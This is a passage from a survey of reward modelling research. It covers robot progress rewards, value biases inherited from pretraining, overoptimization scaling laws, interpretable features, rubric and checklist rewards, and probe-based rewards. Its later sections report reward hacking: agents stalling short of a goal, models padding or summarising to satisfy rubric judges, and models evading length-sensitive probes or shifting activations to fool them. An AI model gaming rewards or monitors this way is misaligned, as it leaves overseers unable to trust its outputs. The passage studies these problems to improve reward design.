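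A progress score is closer to a value than to a reward, so using it as a reward risks the mistake that Marklund and colleagues describe. If finishing ends the attempt, an agent that receives the score at every step can earn more by staying just short of the goal than by reaching it, since fifty steps with a score of 0.9 add up to 45. Lee and colleagues remove this incentive by giving a single score at the end of each attempt.

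### Reading the reward from a token probability

Further training may be unnecessary if the pretrained model can already judge whether a task is complete. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, show a model the video so far, add a statement that the robot completes the task, and ask whether the statement is true. The reward is

r_t = log P("True" | video up to time t, instruction).

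The researchers read the probability the model assigns to "True" as the next token, so the model doesn't have to write an answer. If that probability rises from 1% to 50% during an attempt, the reward rises from −4.6 to −0.7.

The results depended heavily on how the model was queried. An older method has the model write a progress number for each frame of the video. With Qwen3-VL 8B, the correlation between these numbers and the true order of the frames was 0.218 on Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of robot data. Token probabilities from the same model gave 0.874, and 0.942 on the researchers' own benchmark, so the model had information about progress that its written numbers did not capture. A version with 32 billion parameters did slightly better on Open X-Embodiment (0.890) but worse on the researchers' benchmark (0.864). With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the correlation was only 0.430,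 perhaps because its interface forces a chat format on every question.

A reward that only tracked elapsed time would score a perfect 1 on this measure, since successful videos progress as time passes. Chen and colleagues therefore also paired videos with the wrong instructions. The average reward fell from −1.68 to −5.04, which corresponds to a typical probability falling from about 19% to under 1%. They had also tried using the probability of the whole instruction as the reward, but it worked less well. They suspect this is because the word "apple" becomes probable when an apple is in view, whether or not the robot has peeled it.

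### How well these rewards carry over to new robots

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these systems, learns from comparisons as well as progress scores. The researchers collected over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on them. A failed attempt has no obvious progress score, but they can pair it with a successful one and train the model to prefer the success.

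Robometer was tested on 976 new recordings from three universities, including three kinds of robot or hand absent from its training data. The score was Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that a reward puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. Robometer scored 0.64, compared with 0.50 and 0.47 for the two RoboReward models. Part of the gain came from the extra data, since Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's training data.

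When Liang and colleagues replaced the pretrained vision-language model with a smaller network trained on the same million recordings, τ fell to 0.01. Because the replacement was also smaller, the test doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, but it shows that training on a million robot recordings didn't make up for losing the larger model. General pretraining was not enough on its own either. After training on about 11,000 recordings of robot failures and corrections, the plain Qwen3-VL scored at most 0.10 on that dataset, while Robometer scored 0.44 before any training on it and 0.80 afterwards.

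In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built three rewards from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. One estimates progress, one judges whether the task is complete, and one picks the later of two frames. The labels come from timing alone, so a frame 60% of the way through a demonstration counts as 60% progress. They used each reward to improve an existing policy on simulated tasks that were not in the training data. The progress reward raised the policy's success rate from 55.6% to 58.9%, while the simulator's true reward raised it to 60.7%. Adding the three learned rewards together gave 55.3%, worse than any of them alone.

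The table puts three separate tests side by side.

| Reward | τ on new recordings (Liang and colleagues) | Frame order on Open X-Embodiment (Chen and colleagues) | Success after training (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.47 | – | 53.4% |
| Robometer | 0.64 | 0.838 | 57.4% |
| TOPReward | 0.13 | 0.874 | 51.1% |
| Progress reward of *Large Reward Models* | – | – | 58.9% |

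In every column, the method developed by the researchers who ran the test scored best, and RoboReward also came first on its own benchmark. Choices of prompt, recordings and settings probably explain part of this. The tests also measure different things. TOPReward orders the frames of successful videos very well, but it was poor at ranking failures below successes in the test by Liang and colleagues. In the last column, training with RoboReward or TOPReward left the policy worse than at the start, but the differences are small and each figure comes from a single training run.

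The effects were larger on real robots. Wu and colleagues scored 60 recorded attempts at each of four tasks and retrained the policy on the better ones. Success rose on all four tasks with their progress reward. When Qwen3-VL scored the attempts without further training, success at pulling a tissue from its box rose from 8% to 95%, the best result for that task, but success at opening a drawer fell from 47% to 18%. The same pretrained model can therefore be an excellent reward for one task and a harmful one for another. Liang and colleagues found a related problem with RoboReward, which often gave the highest score to a robot that had picked up the wrong object.

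### Values that reward models inherit

Language reward models start from models trained on far more text than any preference collection contains, and this text may already favour some values over others. In the vocabulary-wide search of Christian, Kirk and colleagues, a reward model built on Google's Gemma ranked "love" highest and one built on Meta's Llama ranked "freedom" highest, although both had learned from the same preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) investigates the source of this difference.

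One study used a word list from psychology that separates agency (words about personal achievement, such as "success" and "freedom") from communion (words about relationships, such as "love" and "family"). Ten leading reward models, all built on Llama or Gemma, scored these words as answers to 54 questions. Half of the questions asked for the greatest thing ever, or something similar, and half asked for the worst.

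For the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. For the negative questions the pattern reversed, as it should if the rankings reflect values and not just how common the words are. The differences were of medium size, about 0.4 standard deviations. They also appeared at the top of the rankings, the part that matters most once a system optimizes the reward. On average, the ten highest-ranked answers of a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words, while those of a Llama-based model included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. On a second word list, about moral concerns, Llama-based models favoured authority and fairness, and Gemma-based models favoured care, loyalty and sanctity. For the negative questions, only the difference for care clearly reversed.

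Christian and colleagues found the same gap in the underlying models, before any reward training. They compared the probabilities that a small Gemma and a small Llama assign to 82 of the words, and the gap appeared in both the original pretrained versions and the versions trained to follow instructions.

To compare more models, they treated the difference between two language models as a reward. The log-ratio that direct preference optimization uses as a reward works for any two models and gives the reward that would turn one into the other. Very rare tokens distort it, so the researchers weight each token by its average probability:

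score = ½(p + q)(log q − log p),

where p is the token's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. If "Freedom" has p = 0.01 and q = 0.30, its score is about 0.53. A meaningless fragment with p = 10^−9 and q = 10^−6 has a log-ratio twice as large, but its score is practically zero.

"Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of three Gemma models with seven Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters. The gap grew with the size of the Gemma model in every case and with the size of the Llama model in all cases but one. This is direct evidence against the hope that larger models converge on one set of values, though it comes from a single question and two words. Some of the growth may come from larger models concentrating their probability on fewer answers, which raises the weights in the formula.

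### How much preference data it takes to remove the bias

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using the same preference data and settings for both. With 77,000 comparisons from the developer Skywork, the gap was widest at the start of training and narrowed for about the first third, but it never closed.

Increasing the data from a second collection from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons brought the two models closer together, but it took about 100,000 to make them close. With Alibaba's Qwen as the base, which favours communion even more than Gemma does, the reward model still differed from both of the others after 100,000. Two published reward models also differed widely from each other, despite being trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers had used a method designed to preserve the original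 model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its preferences.

The experiments that varied the amount of training data adjusted only a small set of parameters added to small models, so full retraining might remove more of the bias. The answers were also single words. Christian, Kirk and colleagues had found similar patterns in somewhat longer answers, but nobody has measured the gap in ordinary conversation.

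How the bias gets from the language model into the reward is still unclear. The output layer normally starts with random weights, so the bias presumably comes through the embedding. With a frozen encoder, a single comparison moves the reward weights along h_chosen − h_rejected, as described earlier, so it changes the reward of any other answer x in proportion to

h_x · (h_chosen − h_rejected).

Suppose this difference is (1, 0), and the base model represents "freedom" as (0.6, 0.8) and "love" as (0.2, 0.98). The comparison then raises the reward of "freedom" three times as much as the reward of "love", although no rater compared the two. With another base model, the reward of "love" might rise more. Further comparisons correct this only if they include answers that differ in the relevant way. Comparisons of computer code or recipes rarely show how raters value freedom and love.

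### What happens when a system optimizes the reward hard

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as a system optimizes a learned one. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to label comparisons, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized the smaller models' rewards and tracked the gold reward.

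They measured optimization by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far the system's answer probabilities have moved from the original ones. Picking the best of n answers gives a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold reward followed

- R = d(α − βd) for picking the best of n answers,
- R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

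Both curves rise and then fall. The first peaks at d = α/2β, with a height of α²/4β. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.25, which requires choosing from about 1,400 answers. If a better reward model lowers β to 0.16, the peak rises to 1.56, and reaching it requires about 47,000 answers.

Larger reward models had higher peaks, and the constants changed smoothly with size. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Increasing the policy's size from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters barely changed the divergence at which the peak occurred.

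The true reward falls only when errors in the learned reward grow as the system moves into unfamiliar situations, as happened with the reward for joint speed that made a robot arm spin. Random error can't explain the fall. If the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise of equal variance, and both are normally distributed, half of any apparent gain is real, so the true reward still rises. Systems without a separate reward model behave the same way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods such as direct preference optimization and found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

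Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their model, the true rewards of answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N such draws exceeds the average by about σ√(2 log N). M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which a share p suits any given prompt, and nothing is known about the rest. Limiting the divergence to K imposes a similar ceiling, so that

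gain ≤ σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

With p = 0.01, 100,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ, and a million allow at most 4.5σ, so ten times as much human work raises the maximum gain by 14%. The formula also implies that K, which sets how hard to optimize, should grow only as fast as the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model made comparisons in place of people, and three Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learned from between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. The best gold reward each Qwen3 model could reach grew in line with √(log M), which explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. For the smallest model, log M fitted almost as well. Growth was also slow for the larger reward models.

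In the theory, a comparison gives information only about the answers being compared, so representations play no role. A good embedding should let a reward model learn about many answers from each comparison. But real networks showed the same slow growth, which suggests that this advantage changes the constants more than the shape of the curve, at least at these sizes.

Inherited values can change which answers a model gives without lowering the gold reward. Suppose two answers are equally good, one in praise of freedom and one in praise of love, and the reward is 0.2 higher for the first. A rater who followed this reward would choose the first 55% of the time, which is hard to tell from chance. Aouad and colleagues describe an idealized form of reinforcement learning that multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(c × reward), where c is the strength of optimization. If the two answers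 start out equally likely and c = 20, the odds in favor of the first become e^4, or about 55 to 1. The answer in praise of love nearly disappears, but the gold reward doesn't fall because both answers are equally good.

### A head start and a lasting influence

The best case for relying on pretraining comes from reward models trained without human judgments. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) cut mathematical web pages into pieces and trained reward models to prefer the true continuation of each piece to continuations of other pieces. Training on only 11 million tokens raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by up to 7.7 percentage points, with gains of 16.1 points on mathematics and 5.4 on safety. When used to select among sampled answers to mathematics problems, the reward models matched or beat some models of similar size trained on curated preferences.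 Fan and colleagues conclude that much of what reward models normally learn from people's preferences may already be latent in text.

These figures are peaks during training, so they somewhat overstate performance. Much of the benchmark also rewards correctness and relevance, which raters mostly agree about and ordinary text contains plenty of evidence about. Ordinary text also contains evidence about freedom and love, but Llama and Gemma had different preferences between the two after training.

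Both readings of the evidence are therefore right, but about different distinctions. Where nearly all text and nearly all raters agree, a pretrained model greatly reduces the amount of human data needed. Where people reasonably differ, the choice of base model partly determines the reward, and more comparisons of the usual kind may not change that. A designer can look for such cases by training two reward models on the same comparisons, starting from different developers' base models, and examining the answers they rank differently. This test would have exposed the gap between Llama and Gemma. It can't expose a bias that both base models share, and neither can an experiment like that of Gao and colleagues, in which the gold model and its imitators all came from OpenAI's GPT-3 family.

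## Putting named features on top of a learned model

Comparing two reward models can show that they score freedom and love differently, but neither model has a weight on "freedom" that a designer could inspect or change. Several designs try to give a reward named features while still relying heavily on a neural network. The most hand-written of these adds one learned feature to a designer's list. In the least hand-written, an algorithm finds directions in preference data, and people name them afterwards.

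### Four written features and a learned one

Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, used the reward

r(s) = w_written · φ_written(s) + w_learned φ_learned(s).

In their driving simulator, another car moves from the right lane into the middle one. The four hand-written features measure lane position, speed, heading and closeness to the other car. The fifth feature is the output of a small network that takes the car's position across the road, heading, speed and distance from the other car.

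Fifteen licensed drivers each compared 100 pairs of paths for training and validation, and another 75 pairs for the test. The learned feature improved the predictions for 14 of them, by between 2% and 21%. It did not help for the driver whose choices the written features already predicted best, and the path planned for that driver with the new reward was also unsafe. Nearly all drivers got the same best path with the written features alone, but adding the learned feature produced paths that differed between drivers.

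Katz and colleagues then plotted the learned feature for one driver. It was highest when the car pointed straight down the road and fell near the other car and outside the lanes, so it largely repeated what the hand-written features already measured. For some drivers, the learned feature favoured turning right, and the hand-written heading feature cancelled this out. Anyone who read only the weights on the four hand-written features would therefore misjudge what the reward favours.

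The learned feature also depended on which inputs the designer chose. The network received only the distance to the other car, so the feature could not distinguish being ahead from being behind. After the researchers added an input for whether the gap was growing, they found that the driver in the plot preferred being ahead. The training pairs were also limited. The researchers generated every path by optimizing some weighting of the hand-written features, so the paths may have differed little in anything those features left out.

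### Generating candidates and selecting from them

A program can also write the list. Baimukashev and colleagues, whose selection method came up earlier, have a mathematical reason for including products of two state variables among their candidates. The covariance of two variables is

cov(x, y) = E[xy] − E[x]E[y],

so a policy that matches the demonstrator's averages of x, y and xy also matches how x and y vary together. With all the candidates, matching features means matching the average state and the spread around it.

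A second paper, *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2024), added products of three variables to the candidate features. A robot described by 17 numbers then has 1,139 candidates. The researchers also added some poor paths labelled with low probabilities, so that a useful feature had to separate good behaviour from bad. The table gives average scores under the true reward for four simulated robots. The network column is for adversarial IRL, which trains a reward network to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the policy's.

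| Robot | Hand-made features | Selected features | Reward network | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 975 | 2,110 | 1,289 | 2,901 |
| Walker2d | 1,233 | 3,108 | 1,856 | 4,242 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,991 | 5,514 | 5,264 | 6,806 |
| Ant | 1,095 | 2,236 | −1,189 | 1,970 |

The selected rewards had 10 to 20 weights, while the network had 609 parameters. Scores for Ant varied so much between runs that the apparent win over the demonstrator means little. Baimukashev and colleagues note that adversarial methods need a lot of data, which was not available here.

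These rewards are easy to write down but can be hard to understand. Anyone can check the product of a joint angle, a joint speed and a height, but it doesn't correspond to anything a user would ask for.

### Nineteen named scores

Nobody can write a formula for a text's helpfulness, so a model has to compute it. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 outputs that have names such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Each output is a weighted sum of the numbers in a frozen embedding, with the weights fitted to ratings from eight existing datasets. Ratings carry information that comparisons discard. For example, two answers rated 1 and 5 give the same comparison as two answers rated 2 and 3.

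A second network, the gating network, reads the prompt and sets the weights:

r = Σ gᵢ(prompt) × (scoreᵢ − λᵢ × verbosity).

The weights gᵢ are never negative and add up to 1. Safety should get a large weight when a prompt invites a dangerous answer, but not when it asks a mathematics question. Wang and colleagues trained this network on ordinary comparisons. They subtracted verbosity because most of the scores rose with it, and they chose each λᵢ so that the adjusted score was uncorrelated with verbosity on one reference dataset. A correction fitted to a fixed set of answers may fail on answers a trained system later writes, as Lamparth and colleagues found for other biases.

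On the first version of RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the plain Bradley-Terry reward model that supplied its embedding. The gain was largest on difficult chat questions (from 65.1 to 76.8) and reasoning (from 86.4 to 97.3), while ordinary chat fell from 99.4 to 96.9. ArmoRM also learned from the extra ratings, so the gain can't be credited to the named scores alone. The names describe only the model's outputs. The "helpfulness" score is whatever function of the embedding best predicts the ratings with that label, and the embedding itself is still as hard to interpret as before.

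### Criteria written for each question

Nineteen scores for every prompt are still a fixed list. A rubric is a list of criteria for one particular prompt, such as "tells the user to call an ambulance". Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compute

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where cⱼ is 1 if a language model acting as judge finds that the answer meets criterion j, and 0 otherwise. This is a linear reward with yes-or-no features, except that a language model both writes the features and computes them.

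OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote between 7 and 20 criteria per prompt, guided by a reference answer, and labelled each one. The researchers converted the labels into weights, with 1.0 for "essential", 0.7 for "important", 0.3 for "optional" and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10. That version generally worked better, but the judge weighs the criteria internally, so the weights can't be seen.

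Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical conversations and tested it on HealthBench, a set of such conversations with criteria written by physicians. The model scored 23.9% when the judge rated answers without a rubric and 31.7% when the judge could compare them with a reference answer. Rubrics that a language model wrote from reference answers gave 35.9%, about the same as rubrics written by people (34.8%). Rubrics it wrote without reference answers gave 32.0%. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each prompt.

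*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared checklists with trained reward models, which were missing from those baselines. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model was given answers of varying quality to each of 130,000 instructions and wrote weighted yes-or-no questions about the ways an answer could fail. The same model then scored new answers on each question, with help from small programs for tasks such as counting words. The researchers used each kind of reward to choose the better of two answers and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the choices.

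| Test of the trained model | Before training | Skywork reward | ArmoRM reward | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBench: meets all constraints | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 75.3 |
| InFoBench: requirements met | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
| Arena-Hard: general requests | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval: general requests, adjusted for length | 36.2 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 37.1 |

Checklists helped on all four tests, most clearly where the instructions contained a list of demands. The Skywork reward was better for general requests. As a judge of fixed pairs, the checklist reward was worse than both reward models on most of RewardBench, and on safety it scored 71.4, against 93.0 for Skywork and 90.5 for ArmoRM. Accuracy on fixed pairs was again a poor guide to what a model learns from a reward. The checklists also required a lot of computation, since scoring the answers took about four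 days on eight high-end graphics cards.

### Meeting the criteria and missing the point

In early runs by Viswanathan and colleagues, some models learned to write an overview of an answer instead of the answer. The researchers added a criterion to every checklist that the response should address the request directly and without padding. Later work suggests that such failures have two separate causes.

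One cause is a lenient judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, and had three frontier models check the results. During medical training, the share of newly credited criteria that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting half of a two-part requirement or crediting something the answer only implied. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for both training and evaluation, so their HealthBench gains may partly reflect its leniency, though that can't explain their smaller gains on multiple-choice science questions.

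The other cause is the rubric itself, which a better judge doesn't fix. After medical training with the stronger judge, the three frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something and only 8.6% rewarded the absence of a fault. Listing the facts that a good answer contains is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead.

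*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding the criteria up. In any weighted sum, a large enough gain on one criterion makes up for a loss on another. The cup's user accepts this trade-off, since with weights of −1 and −3 the arm should cross the laptop if the way round is longer than 3.5 metres. But when a patient needs an ambulance, good advice about drinking water does not make up for failing to say so. Yet in tests on the untrained model's answers, deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, while mentioning one more relevant item raised it by 7.3.

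This weakness appeared during training, when a 4-billion-parameter model's score on detailed medical criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while its score on physicians' separate criteria for whether the answer suited the user fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The model answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Shortening answers by 42% did not restore the score on the physicians' criteria, so length was not the main problem.

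The proposed remedy groups the criteria and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Suppose an answer meets nine of ten equally weighted criteria, missing only "call an ambulance". A simple sum gives it 0.9. If the missed criterion belongs to a group of six, the answer gets 0.4, less than the 0.6 for an answer that meets only those six. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. The full method, which also gives each group a condition that cancels its credit, scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria and 35.0 on the detailed ones. Its score on the physicians' criteria is still far below the untrained model's, although that model's cautious answers left out much of what the detailed criteria ask for. The damage also depends on the subject, since judges without a rubric preferred the trained models in writing and dialogue.

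Other papers change the criteria instead. *RubricArmor* (2026) fixes defects in rubrics before training, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides some of the criteria at each training step, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises them in response to the model's errors. With all three, a person can still read the criteria and object to them.

### Probes as the reward

A judge reads the answer and writes a verdict. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, instead read the verdict from a model's internal numbers, with the kind of probe that other researchers use for inspection. Their aim was to make Google's Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, state fewer falsehoods in long answers. The system works in four stages:

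1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and a second estimates the probability that each claim is false.
2. For each suspect claim, the model decides in a separate context whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a short statement.
3. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. The reward multiplies this score by two ratings from the original model, for legibility and for staying on topic. Because the parts multiply, a zero in one wipes out the others.
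4. Reinforcement learning trains the model to earn more of this reward.

Prasad and colleagues trained the probes on examples that Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled using web search. They estimate that 300 training steps would have cost $344,064 with Gemini as the grader, compared with about $3,818 using the probes. The probes were also nearly 15 percentage points better at picking successful statements than Gemma's written ratings of its own work, so Gemma's embedding contained information that was missing from its ratings.

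The complete system reduced false claims by 58%, but reinforcement learning accounts for only part of this. Ten percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims initially, and 13 came from successful retractions and corrections. The other 35 came from inserting the retractions and corrections while the model was writing, which led it to make fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. With the same monitoring and similar insertions, the untrained model already made roughly 31% fewer false claims. The probes also missed 44% of the trained model's false claims. The model made about 63 claims per answer both before and after training, so it did not simply become vaguer.

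The main worry about this design is that training will make the probe unreliable. A model can raise a probe's score by writing something true, or by changing its internal activations so that the probe scores the same false sentence as true. Prasad and colleagues prevent the second by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which processes the text that the trained model wrote, so the reward depends only on the text. As with any reward model, false text can still earn a high reward if the probe scores it as true.

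To check for damage, Prasad and colleagues used the reward probes to choose the best of 32 statements, once with the frozen model's internal numbers and once with the trained model's. The success rates were nearly the same. This is encouraging, but it covers only 360 steps of training on one behaviour, and they allow that longer training could change the result. The type of probe matters too. According to *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), simple probes that averaged over an answer or read only its last token were so sensitive to length that models easily evaded them as answers grew.

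### Directions found first and named afterwards

Prasad and colleagues decided in advance to look for factual correctness. A sparse autoencoder, which Dhimoila and colleagues used to compare networks, needs no such decision. If its candidate concepts are directions dᵢ in the embedding, with strengths fᵢ, then, as Nadaf writes it,

r ≈ Σ fᵢ (w · dᵢ) + constant.

A direction with w · dᵢ = −0.5 and a strength of 2 lowers the reward by 1. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds an autoencoder into a reward model and trains the model on ordinary comparisons. *SteerRM* (2026) leaves an existing reward model as it is and suppresses the directions that respond to formatting.

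The names come from automatic descriptions of the text that activates each direction, and they don't always suit the task. *SparseRM* (2025) lists the ten most prominent directions for a reward about truthfulness and finds that four relate to judging whether a statement is correct. The list includes "WRONG, untrue remarks", but also "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling".

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, look for directions in the comparisons themselves. For each of 550,000 comparisons, they subtract the rejected answer's embedding from the chosen one's. Principal component analysis then finds the direction in which these differences vary most, then the direction of most variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The researchers keep the first 100 directions and use each as a separate reward.

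A new user makes a few comparisons, and every direction receives a weight

kᵢ = e^(−Lᵢ) / Σ e^(−Lⱼ),

where Lᵢ is the average Bradley-Terry penalty of direction i on that user's choices. With only two directions and penalties of 0.2 and 1.2, the weights would be 0.73 and 0.27. On a test of five tastes, including humour and scientific rigour, a plain reward layer on a small Gemma model predicted 71.4% of choices. With five comparisons for each taste, the weighted directions predicted 90.0%.

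Most of that gain came from adapting to the taste. The plain layer did not use the five comparisons, and 100 random directions weighted in the same way reached 84.8%. Principal component analysis also makes little use of what people chose. Swapping every chosen answer with its rejected one would leave the directions unchanged, so they describe how paired answers differ but not which answer people prefer.

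Luo and colleagues named directions after the tests on which they did best. One direction was the best of the 100 at predicting choices about humour (96.4%) and tied for best on user-friendliness (79.8%), so either name would fit. They did not examine each direction individually and warn that some may capture harmful preferences.

### Who names, who computes, who weighs

| Design | Who names the features | What computes them | What sets the weights |
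|---|---|---|---|
| Written features plus one (Katz and colleagues) | The designer; researchers interpret the fifth afterwards | Formulas and a small network | The user's comparisons |
| Selected products (Baimukashev and colleagues) | Nobody; each has a formula | The formulas | Demonstrations |
| ArmoRM (Wang and colleagues) | The makers of the rating datasets | A linear layer on a language model | A network that reads the prompt |
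| Rubrics (Gunjal and colleagues) | A language model or an expert, for each prompt | A judge model | Fixed values, or the judge |
| Probes (Prasad and colleagues) | The researchers | Probes trained on a stronger model's labels | The researchers, who multiply the parts |
| Sparse autoencoders | Automatic descriptions, afterwards | The autoencoder | Comparisons |
| Principal components (Luo and colleagues) | Researchers, afterwards | Fixed directions in an embedding | A few comparisons from each user |

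A name chosen beforehand can turn out to be wrong, as when someone checks the claims that a probe for factual correctness scores highly and finds that they are false. If the designer instead names a feature after looking at examples, the name will fit those examples, so they can't count as evidence for it. The designer has to use the name to predict how the feature will respond to new answers, and then test that prediction.
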